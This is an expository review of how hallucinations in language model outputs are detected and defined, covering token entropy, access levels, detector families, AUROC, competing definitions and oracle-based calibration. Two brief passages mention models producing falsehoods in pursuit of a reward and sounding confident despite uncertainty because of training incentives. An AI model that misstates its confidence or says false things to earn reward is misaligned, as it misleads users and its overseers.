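# Detecting hallucinations across models, tasks and definitions

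## What a hallucination detector reads and how it is scored

A hallucination detector is a program that gives each output of a language model a numerical score for how likely it is to be false or invented. Language models write fluent text whether or not it is true, so anyone who relies on them in medicine, law or finance needs a way to find the bad answers without checking every one by hand.

Judging an output false or invented requires a standard, so from here on, a hallucination means an output that breaks a stated standard. The two common standards are truth about the world and support by a source, such as the document that the model had to summarise. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, that an output can meet one standard and fail the other. A summary can add a true fact that is not in the document, or faithfully repeat the document's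 own mistake.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "oracle" for whatever applies the standard, such as a human expert or a second language model prompted to grade answers. The oracle returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a faithful output. A detector is a cheap substitute for an oracle, which is usually too slow or too expensive to run on every answer in daily use.

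### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The software then picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give an answer a probability of 0.36.

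Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and ln is the natural logarithm. If only two tokens have any real chance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while equal probabilities give 0.69, the maximum for two options. More options allow higher entropy. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which comes to about 0.90. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is ln 100,000, or roughly 11.5.

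The usual reason for expecting entropy to be related to truth, which Villani and colleagues adopt, is that entropy depends on how well the training data support an answer. When the support is strong, the context concentrates probability on a few plausible tokens and entropy is low, but when it is weak, probability spreads over more tokens and entropy rises.

Entropy is only loosely linked to hallucination. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares a model split between "big" and "small" with one split between "big" and "huge". If the probabilities match, both have the same entropy, although only the first model's options contradict each other. Entropy can also be low when an answer is wrong, because a model may state a falsehood from its training data with full confidence. Villani and colleagues concede that no entropy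 test can catch an error whose entropies look just like those of a faithful answer.

### Three levels of access

The signals a detector can compute depend on what the model's owner exposes. With text-only access, the detector gets only the output, though it may be able to send the model further prompts. With probability access, it also gets token probabilities. Internal access adds the hidden states, which are lists of numbers the network computes on the way to its next-token probabilities, and often the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

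Internal access is typically feasible only for a model that runs on one's own machines, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes. Companies that sell access to closed models through an API do not share the hidden states. Some return probabilities, but only for the few most probable tokens at each step. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. It rescales their probabilities to sum to one before computing entropy, which lowers the maximum entropy to ln 20, about 3.0.

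Access to token probabilities can also disappear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) had stopped working within days. The thread also describes partial support in the GPT-5.4 series, where one form of request returned the chosen token's log-probability but an empty list of alternatives. Some detectors need only the chosen token's probability, but computing entropy requires the alternatives as well. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user on Google's forum reported that neither model returned log-probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports, not company policy, but a detector built on probabilities depends on a feature that its user does not control.

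*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* suggests one workaround, which is to feed the closed model's answer through a separate open model and compute the entropy there. Belikova and Rykov warn that this replaces the original signal with a different one. The entropy then measures the second model's uncertainty about the text rather than the first model's uncertainty in writing it.

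Papers name these levels inconsistently, and access to token probabilities has been called "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box". *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same outputs, calls text-only methods "black-box", probability methods "gray-box" and internal methods "white-box". Villani and colleagues describe their detector, the calibrated entropy score, as needing only "black-box" access, by which they mean access to token probabilities. Moslonka and Garnier (2025) use the word the same way in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. Belikova and Rykov class token probabilities as "white-box", as do Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*. Here, the terms text-only, probability and internal access replace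 these names, whichever ones a paper uses.

### Families of detectors

The slowest detectors take about a hundred times as long to run as the fastest. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using a single GPU and up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. The timings below are their averages. Other hardware would change the seconds, but probably not the order of magnitude of the gap between the fast and slow methods.

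The cheapest detectors reuse the probabilities from the run that produced the answer. Perplexity takes the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote and exponentiates it. For the three-token answer above, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it comes to about 1.41, where 1 would mean complete certainty at every step. Length-normalised entropy averages the token entropies instead, and so takes in the alternatives as well. The difference can be large. If the chosen token has probability 0.6, perplexity treats the step the same way whether the other 0.4 sits on one rival or on forty rivals with 0.01 each; the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 2.15 in the second. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds in the timings, and length-normalised entropy needs no further run of the model either. (The detector that Li and colleagues list as "LN-Entropy" is a different calculation: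 it averages log-likelihoods over several sampled answers, and took 435 seconds.)

A second approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT compares the original answer with the fresh ones and needs only their text. In one version, a classifier estimates how strongly each fresh answer contradicts each sentence of the original, and the most contradicted sentence determines the score. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten samples that split eight to two between two meanings give 0.50, while ten paraphrases of a single meaning give zero, so a choice between "big" and "huge" does not raise the score. The standard version weights the groups by the model's probabilities, but Goldshtein and colleagues note that a text-only version counts samples instead. Kernel language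 entropy replaces the groups with degrees of similarity, so a near-paraphrase no longer has to be either in a group or out of it.

Detectors that sample extra answers are slow. With five extra answers per question, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each took about 440 seconds, nearly all of it to generate the samples. Villani and colleagues drew ten samples per question.

Another method is to ask the model about its own answer. P(True) puts the question and the answer back into the prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability that the model assigns to an affirmative token. This requires access to token probabilities and at least one more run of the model. A text-only variant asks the model to write its confidence as a number. In the timings, the version that asked for a verdict took 174 seconds, with replies averaging 68 tokens, and the version that asked only for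 a number took 11 seconds.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, so it needs access to the model's internals. The outputs used for training are each labeled 1 or 0. SAPLMA, one of the earlier probes, took 4.6 seconds, about as little time as perplexity. The main effort is in labeling the training outputs beforehand; Li and colleagues set aside 60% of each dataset for training. Belikova and Rykov observe that a probe is also often tied to one architecture, one layer or even one saved version of a model.

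The remaining family checks the output against evidence. If there is a source text, a model trained to recognise support and contradiction can compare the two directly. If there is none, the usual procedure, as Bestetti and colleagues describe it, is to break the output into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each from Wikipedia, a web search or a structured database, and test the claim against it. The cost comes from the searches and from calls to the model that does the comparing. That model is often a judge, meaning a language model prompted to give the verdict. Of the 50 detection methods in the review, 17 use a judge, but only six of those give it any outside references. Without references, a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

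Checking claims against retrieved evidence can catch errors that agreement among samples misses. Belikova and Rykov consider consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support, since a model can repeat the same false claim in every sample. But a true claim may look unsupported when the retrieved evidence is thin.

Bestetti and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 methods they reviewed work from text alone, which they attribute to the most capable models being closed. A user who can get neither hidden states nor probabilities has to pay for repeated samples, judge calls or searches instead.

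### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Turning a detector's scores into decisions requires picking a threshold and flagging every output that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of faithful outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

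A small case can be counted by hand. Say an oracle has labelled five outputs. The three hallucinated ones have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two faithful ones have 0.5 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful output:

| Hallucinated output | Against faithful 0.5 | Against faithful 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher |
| 0.6 | higher | higher |
| 0.4 | lower | higher |

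The hallucinated output scores higher in five pairs out of six, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

The AUROC does not show where to put the threshold. At 0.55 the detector catches two of the three hallucinations and raises no false alarms. At 0.3 it catches all three but also flags one of the two faithful outputs. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged, but a threshold of 0.55 would then flag nothing. A hospital and a trivia app could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same detector. Villani and colleagues suggest setting the highest tolerable false alarm rate, then using labelled outputs set aside for the purpose to find the threshold with the best detection rate within that limit.

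AUROC also doesn't measure how common hallucinations are, which strongly affects how many of the flagged outputs are false alarms. Across the 80 model-dataset pairs in Villani and colleagues' experiments, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 4% to 78%. If 4% of 1,000 outputs were hallucinated, a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would flag 32 hallucinations and 96 faithful answers, so three in four flags would be wrong. If 78% were hallucinated, it would flag 624 hallucinations and 22 faithful answers.

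### One model, one task, one labelling rule

An AUROC depends on the outputs and labels used to compute it, and many detectors became known through results in narrow settings. According to Li and colleagues' survey of original test conditions, SelfCheckGPT was first tested on biographies written by GPT-3, and SAPLMA was first tested with two older open models, mostly on short statements about such things as cities, animals and inventions. Changing only the model or the task can change the AUROC a lot. On tasks where the model has to call a software tool, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. On summarisation, its AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.64.

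The labelling rule is easier to overlook, because changing it leaves both the outputs and the scores untouched. If the original labels for the five outputs were based on truth about the world, the output with a score of 0.6 was labelled hallucinated because it is false. But it accurately repeats an error in the source document, so it becomes faithful when the labels are based on support by the source. That leaves two hallucinated outputs, at 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones, at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated output now has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.67 even though the detector hasn't changed.

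The labelling rule also covers how to treat "I don't know" answers. Li and colleagues remove them before computing AUROC; a benchmark that counted them as faithful, or as failures, would measure something else. Belikova and Rykov conclude that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and that two scores are directly comparable only when the benchmarks are similar enough in what they count as an error, how they label it and which outputs they contain. A detector's published AUROC on one model, task and labelling rule is not evidence that it will do well on others, although it may.

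## Competing definitions of hallucination

Truth and support by a source are not the only standards that researchers use to define hallucination. To compare the definitions, suppose an article about the Apollo 11 Moon landing dates it to 1968 by mistake (the correct year is 1969) and names none of the crew. A model asked for a one-sentence summary could write any of these:

- "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968." This repeats the mistake.
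- "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969." This corrects the mistake from memory, meaning from what the model picked up in training.
- "Apollo 11, commanded by Neil Armstrong, landed on the Moon." This adds a true fact that the article lacks.

### Support by a source

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. By this definition, the 1968 summary is faithful, and the other two are hallucinations even though they are true.

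One definition divides hallucinations by whether their material comes from the source document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the document. For example, one model, summarising an article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign for mayor of London, called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the document does not contain, such as the first name "Nigel", which another model gave to Goldsmith.

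To see how common these errors were, they took 500 BBC articles and collected five summaries of each, four by different models and one by a journalist. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. Counting only words that all three marked, between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written theirs as introductions to the articles, and often included true details that the rest of the article did not repeat. Under a strict standard of source support, most summaries written by professionals can therefore count as containing hallucinations.

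The models' additions were much less reliable. The annotators unanimously judged only about one in nine of the best model's hallucinated summaries to be true. Maynez and colleagues still argue for accepting true additions that improve a summary, but note that researchers have reached no consensus on this.

Later papers kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. The 1969 summary is intrinsic by this definition because it contradicts the article. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, it is arguably extrinsic, since the year 1969 does not appear in the article. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) uses "intrinsic" to mean that an output is internally inconsistent.

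### Truth about the world

Chatbots often answer questions without any source document, and the term "hallucination" now also covers false statements about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which include conflicts with the model's context, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts. If truth is the standard, only the 1968 summary is a hallucination, since it is faithful to the article but false, while the 1969 summary is unfaithful but true.

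Some researchers define hallucination more broadly. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) adds a category for outputs that ignore the user's instructions, for example by exceeding a length limit, even if they contain no false claims.

### Wrong and arbitrary answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a narrower group of errors, which they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. When they repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, using identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

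They leave out errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods that it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these have different causes and that putting them under one name is unhelpful.

A single output is not enough to identify a confabulation, because arbitrariness depends on how the answers vary between runs. If the model copies 1968 from the article every time, the date is wrong but not arbitrary. If some runs give 1968 and others 1969, the 1968 answers are confabulations.

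Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, but the main experiments labeled all incorrect answers as errors, whatever their cause. Averaged over 30 pairings of models and tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores whether different wordings share a meaning. Farquhar and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because their scores also penalize it for missing consistent errors. Semantic entropy also beat a probe that could in principle detect other kinds of error. They take this as a sign that confabulations make up a large share of all errors, but the evidence is indirect because the labels did not separate confabulations from other errors.

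*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, so "I don't know" never counts as one. Only 35% of the recent papers it examined define the term this way. When it re-evaluated 14 detection methods on two models, they mostly gave higher scores to expressions of uncertainty than to confident errors. Such a method may look good if the labels count every failure to answer as a hallucination, but poor if they include only confident mistakes.

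### Consistency with the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed largely at Meta, separates hallucination from factuality. It measures factuality against the world and hallucination against the model's training data and input. Under this definition, a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training data, or gives an answer that has gone out of date since its training, has therefore made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

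One of their reasons is that judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be controversial and has to be updated as the world changes. The training data and the input are fixed for a given model and prompt. They also argue that the two problems need different remedies. Training a model to refuse when it is uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it search results can correct its factual errors.

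*HalluLens* calls a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither confirms nor contradicts it. The 1968 summary is faithful because it matches the article. The 1969 summary is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is factually correct. However, Bang and colleagues accept that factual accuracy may matter more than the instructions in some applications. It is unclear whether the Armstrong summary is a hallucination. It is consistent with both the article and the training data, but the paper's description of intrinsic hallucination also includes content that the input does not support.

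Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so the benchmark uses Wikipedia instead, assuming that major models have trained on it. One test generates 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages. A judge compares each reply with an answer taken from the page, and refusals are counted separately. GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Llama thus had the lower hallucination rate, but it answered only 32% of all the questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

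Another test uses questions about things that do not exist, such as invented animals and medicines, so any description a model gives is a hallucination. Llama-3.1-405B treated the invented thing as real in 7% of cases, and the much smaller Mistral-7B did so in 86%.

The distinction between hallucination and factuality seems to matter less in these tests than in principle. If Wikipedia is right, a factuality test would use the same reference answers to the 5,000 questions. Bang and colleagues also found that models ranked similarly on their questions and on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. The two standards differ when the training data is wrong or out of date, and Wikipedia is a poor proxy for the training data in those cases because it often lacks misconceptions that are widespread in the rest of the data.

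### A reference world, a view and a conflict policy

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all these standards into one scheme. They argue that every definition of hallucination involves three choices, which researchers often leave unstated:

- **The reference world** is whatever determines the truth, such as a document, a database or the state of a chess game. Formally it is W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and R is the set of rules for which states and histories can go together.
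- **The view**, V, is the part of that world that the model can see.
- **The conflict policy**, P, settles which source wins when two disagree.

The input x, the reference world and the policy together determine a truth function T, which marks each claim c as true, false or unknown. An output y is a hallucination when T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y), the set of claims in y.

They work through four tasks, each with its own choices:

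| Task | Reference world | What the model sees | Conflict policy | Example of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article | The article | The whole article | The article is the only authority | Writing that a company beat forecasts that it missed |
| Answering without sources | Facts about the world | Only the question | The facts override the model's memory | Naming Haruki Murakami, not Jon Fosse, as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature |
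| Answering from retrieved documents | The document collection and general knowledge | The retrieved documents | The documents override the model's memory and the wording of the question | Naming the capital of a country that a document identifies as fictional |
| Operating a web page | The page's code | The page's code | The page overrides the instructions | Clicking a "Submit" button that does not exist |

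In the Moon landing example, the reference world and the policy determine which date is false. It is 1969 if the article is the authority and 1968 if the historical record is. The view matters more for explaining an error than for deciding whether there was one, since the model that named Murakami hallucinated even though it had no source.

The Armstrong summary is harder to fit into the unified definition. The article does not establish who commanded the mission, so the claim should be labelled unknown, and only false claims make an output a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues would still count the summary as a hallucination. The unified definition agrees only if the article is treated as complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues describe the source article as complete in their summarising example, but in their retrieval example they label a claim unknown when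 the documents don't support it. Whether their definition covers the earlier ones therefore depends on an assumption about missing information, which benchmark designers would have to state.

They reserve the term for errors in the model's picture of the world. This excludes planning errors, where the model has the facts right but picks a bad action, and incentive errors, where training or a prompt has pushed the model to sound confident despite its uncertainty. However, the formula does not exclude incentive errors, because it checks only whether a claim is false. Separating them from errors in the model's picture of the world would require evidence about its internal state, which an oracle that receives only the input and output does not have.

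A rival view is that hallucination is mainly a failure to admit uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reply that admitting uncertainty does not correct a wrong picture of the world. An agent that has missed a button on a web page can avoid a false statement by saying it is unsure, but still cannot finish the task. Liu and colleagues are right that admitting uncertainty does not make the agent competent, but this does not count against the rival view, because by their own definition an agent that says it is unsure has not hallucinated.

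They concede that whoever designs the evaluation must still make several decisions, including how to split an output into claims, how to treat hedges such as "probably", and which authority to follow when authorities disagree. No complete reference world exists for open-ended questions, so they recommend a limited, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. A label then records whether a claim agrees with the snapshot, which may itself be wrong. Using an oracle in Villani and colleagues' sense requires all the same decisions, even if no one has written them down.

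### Labels from a known world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, applies the definition in settings where the reference world is known, so labels do not have to come from human annotators or a judge. One part has 839 questions about a grid game with rooms, doors, fires and floods, and the game program computes the right answers from its own state. Another part has 350 questions about chess positions. These start from real puzzles and are changed by random legal moves, 14 by default, so that a model cannot rely on familiar openings. A chess engine then computes the answers.

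The remaining part has 529 questions about the logs of an AI agent doing software tasks on a Linux machine. These labels depend on a language model, because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and reference answers from records of how the files had changed, and its ratings determined which questions were kept. Fixed rules score the replies without a judge, but a mistake in a reference answer would still cause a mistake in the label.

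Strong models were much better at describing what they could currently see than at predicting consequences. In the grid game, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate, at 5.0%. It got 0.4% of the questions about what was currently visible wrong, but 25% of those about cause and effect, such as which squares would still be passable as a flood spread.

Extra reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. In the grid game, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on visible facts from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its errors on cause and effect from 19.7% to 24.0%. On the Linux logs, it improved the model's results in every category.

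GPT-5.5 almost never failed the grid questions where the correct response was that there was too little evidence, but it failed 23% of such questions about the Linux logs. The logs are long and messy, which may make a missing answer harder to detect.

Some of the tests include a faulty source, like the Apollo article. In the chess part, the model sees a diagram of the board, and in one condition it also gets a one-line code for the position with two pieces swapped. The policy is to trust the diagram. Adding the faulty code raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. In the grid game, the policy is to trust direct observation, yet even strong models sometimes followed a signpost that contradicted what they had observed.

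Even when the right answer is known, definitions can disagree about whether a wrong answer is a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning from what they call confabulation, so they would probably not apply the term to many of the mistakes about floods or chess moves. The questions about missing evidence also go beyond the benchmark's formal definition, because when the correct reply is "cannot determine", a specific answer counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be true.

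### Why competent detectors disagree

For the three Moon landing summaries, the standards of source support, truth and confabulation give these verdicts:

| Summary | Unsupported by the article (Maynez and colleagues) | False about the world | Confabulation (Farquhar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed in 1968 | No | Yes | No, if every run gives 1968 |
| Landed in 1969 | Yes | No | No |
| Commanded by Neil Armstrong | Yes | No | No |

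A detector that compares each summary with the article should flag the 1969 and Armstrong summaries, while one that searches the web for evidence should flag only the 1968 summary. They disagree on every summary even though both are working as intended, because the first checks whether the article supports the summary and the second checks whether the summary is true. Semantic entropy should flag none of them, as long as repeated runs agree.

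If the detector that compares summaries with the article works perfectly, it gives the 1968 summary the lowest hallucination score. Its AUROC on these three outputs is then 1 if the labels are based on support by the article, but 0 if they are based on truth, because the only false summary scores below both true ones.

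## Handing the definition to an oracle, and three meanings of "agnostic"

Villani and colleagues leave the choice among competing definitions to whoever deploys their detector. The deployer supplies an oracle that applies whichever definition suits the job, and the oracle labels a calibration set once, in advance. The faithful outputs in that set show what normal token entropies look like. A statistical test that needs little compute then checks each new output in place of the oracle.

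Formally, the oracle is a function O(x, y) of an input x and an output y, equal to 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a faithful output. A filter f then goes through the calibration set, where each output comes with h, the list of token entropies recorded as the model wrote it:

- If O(x, y) = 0, then f(x, y, h) = h, and the entropies stay in.
- If O(x, y) = 1, then f(x, y, h) = ⊥, which means that the output drops out.

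Suppose three answers have the entropies (0.1, 0.4), (0.9, 1.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.7), and the oracle labels only the second a hallucination. The five entropies from the other two answers form the reference distribution. A stricter oracle that also rejected the third answer would leave only 0.1 and 0.4. The definition of hallucination affects the detector only by determining which entropies are kept. The calibrated entropy score then compares a new output's mean and maximum entropy with the reference distribution.

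Definitions based on truth or on support by a source fit this function better than some others, because an oracle can check a single output against the facts or the document. Whether an answer is a confabulation depends on how the model's answers vary between runs, and the definition in HalluLens depends on the model's training data. An oracle for either of these would also need information about the model, so each model would need its own oracle.

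The function also returns only 0 or 1. Li and colleagues labeled their benchmark with a judge that could return "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention", and the truth function that Liu and colleagues propose can return "unknown". Anyone who turns either one into an oracle has to decide whether "I don't know" counts as 0 or 1. Villani and colleagues asked their judge only for "correct" or "incorrect" and gave it no rule for refusals, although one of their datasets, SQuAD v2, includes questions that have no answer.

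### What different oracles can decide

| Oracle | What it can decide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Any definition the expert understands | Working time for every output |
| Judge with a gold answer | Whether the output agrees with a known correct answer, however it is worded | Gold answers, plus model calls |
| Judge with no reference | Whether the output looks false, given what the judge knows | Model calls |
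| Word-overlap rule | Whether the output shares enough words with a gold answer | Gold answers, then almost nothing |
| Program | Anything it can compute, such as a sum, the state of a game or whether code passes its tests | Writing the program or tests, then almost nothing |

Villani and colleagues mainly used judges with gold answers. GPT-4.1-nano labelled the outputs of the open models and GPT-5.4 labelled those of the closed ones, with 20 answers per call. The ten models gave roughly 38,000 answers in total, so labelling them took about 1,900 calls. An expert who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 600 hours.

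They also relabelled the answers with two word-overlap rules. One of these, token F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the gold answer with the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer. An answer counts as faithful if it scores at least 0.5. In one of their examples, the gold answer is "RAND Corp" and GPT-4.1-nano answered "Nader works at the RAND Corporation." The judge accepted this, but the only shared word is "RAND", so token F1 is 0.29 and the answer would count as a hallucination. The rule can also accept wrong answers. For a question about the number of long non-coding RNAs in the human genome, the gold answer is "between 10,000 and 20,000". The answer "between 10,000 and 90,000" would score 0.75 and pass.

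A judge can also work without any reference. *From Tokens to Semantics*, a 2026 paper on detectors for closed models, describes a "blind judge" that is given only the question and the answer. Its prompt lists warning signs such as "suspiciously specific details" and false confidence about obscure topics. The judge returns a probability, so it needs a cut-off before it can serve as an oracle. That probability measures how suspicious the answer looks to the judge, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true.

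Programs are the most reliable oracles where they apply, as in HalluWorld's grid game, but most questions people ask a chatbot have answers that no program can check. Even for code, passing the tests shows only that the code works in the cases the tests cover.

### Three claims inside one word

Villani and colleagues call their framework "agnostic to the model, task, or hallucination taxonomy". That could mean any of three things: that the procedure runs unchanged in a new setting, that a score or threshold keeps its meaning there, or that the detector is equally accurate everywhere. Each claim could hold for models, tasks or definitions, and each needs its own experiment:

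| Claim | New model | New task | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure runs unchanged | Apply the same steps to another model | Apply them to summaries, code or long answers | Replace the oracle and repeat the calibration |
| The threshold keeps its meaning | Recalibrate on the new model, keep the old threshold, and compare false alarm and detection rates | Do the same for a new task | Do the same on the same outputs with a new oracle |
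| Accuracy is equal | Compare AUROC between models on the same questions, with one oracle | Compare AUROC between tasks for one model | Relabel the same outputs and compare AUROC |

Villani and colleagues ran the same procedure on ten models and eight datasets of questions and maths problems. It cannot run on models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It also needs answers of some length, and the experiments left out multiple-choice tests because one or two tokens give too few entropies to compare. The procedure can run under any definition of hallucination, since its filter accepts any oracle that returns 0 or 1. Other detectors can do this too. A probe can learn from any oracle's labels, and perplexity runs unchanged under every definition because it uses no labels.

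**The threshold.** The paper describes its scores as "comparable across models and tasks without threshold recalibration". Each score is computed from positions in the reference distribution, so it lies between 0 and 1 whether a model's entropies are usually high or low. This common scale does not guarantee that a threshold of 0.8 gives the same false alarm rate for every model and task. A longer answer, for instance, has more chances to contain one very high entropy.

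The experiments do not settle whether a threshold chosen for one model or task works for another. Villani and colleagues built a separate reference distribution for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs and reported AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. They did keep one threshold fixed while varying the length of artificial sequences drawn from a pool of token entropies, but that tests only the effect of length.

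Changing the definition of hallucination can change a threshold's detection and false-alarm rates even if every score stays the same. For the five outputs in the earlier AUROC example, a threshold of 0.55 caught two of three hallucinations with no false alarms when the labels recorded whether each output was true. If the labels instead record whether the source supports each output, the same threshold catches one of two hallucinations and wrongly flags one of three faithful outputs.

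**Accuracy.** The strongest meaning of "agnostic" is equal accuracy, which the score does not achieve across models or tasks. When calibrated with the oracle's labels, its AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Llama-2-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B on SVAMP, a set of maths problems. Villani and colleagues do not claim equal accuracy, though a reader could easily take "agnostic" that way. They report a median AUROC of 0.67 for closed models and 0.64 for open ones as evidence that the method carries over. Different judges labelled the two groups, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in judges.

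Their tables do not show how AUROC changes between the judge's labels and the word-overlap labels, so they do not test whether the detector is equally accurate across definitions. All three labelling rules also compare an answer with the same gold answer. A fuller test would include a different standard, such as whether a source document supports the answer. It would also have to check that the detector responds to the new definition, because the calibration labels have very little effect on how the score ranks outputs.

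### Other places to put the definition

A detector can also get its definition of hallucination from its training labels, as a probe does. Changing the definition then means relabelling the training outputs and retraining the detector. A model trained to recognise whether a source entails a claim is less flexible, because it can only test whether a source supports a claim.

The most flexible option is to write the definition into the prompt of a model that judges each output. Changing the definition then takes only a new prompt, but each judgment requires a model call, an expense that Villani and colleagues wanted to avoid.

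Small differences in a prompt's wording can change which answers count as hallucinations. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), one prompt gives the judge some evidence and defines a hallucinated answer as one that, among other faults, "adds specifics absent from the source". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a prompt that compares answers with a reference and applies nearly the opposite rule. It does not count correct details missing from the reference as hallucinations, or answers that are wrong but vague. If the judge has only the article about Apollo 11, the summary that names Neil Armstrong is a hallucination under the first prompt but not under the second.

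Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, let the detector choose its criteria for each question. Their method, HCPD, is meant for auditors such as social media platforms, which see a text but not the model that wrote it or any reference. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7b receives the question, the answer and five general criteria: factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social. It derives specific criteria from these, weights each one, and returns an overall score from 1 to 10, where 10 means no hallucination. The stated formula is s = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on criterion i and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. By default, the detector does this five times and averages the scores.

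In one example, the answer given for the location of the 1948 Winter Olympics is "Norway" (it was Switzerland). HCPD gave factual grounding a weight of 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision 20% each, and its final score was 1. A weighted average of 1 is possible only if every criterion scores 1, yet HCPD found no temporal problem in its written analysis. The prompt also requires only an overall score, not one for each criterion. The final score therefore looks more like a general verdict than the result of the formula, which makes the weights less useful as an explanation.

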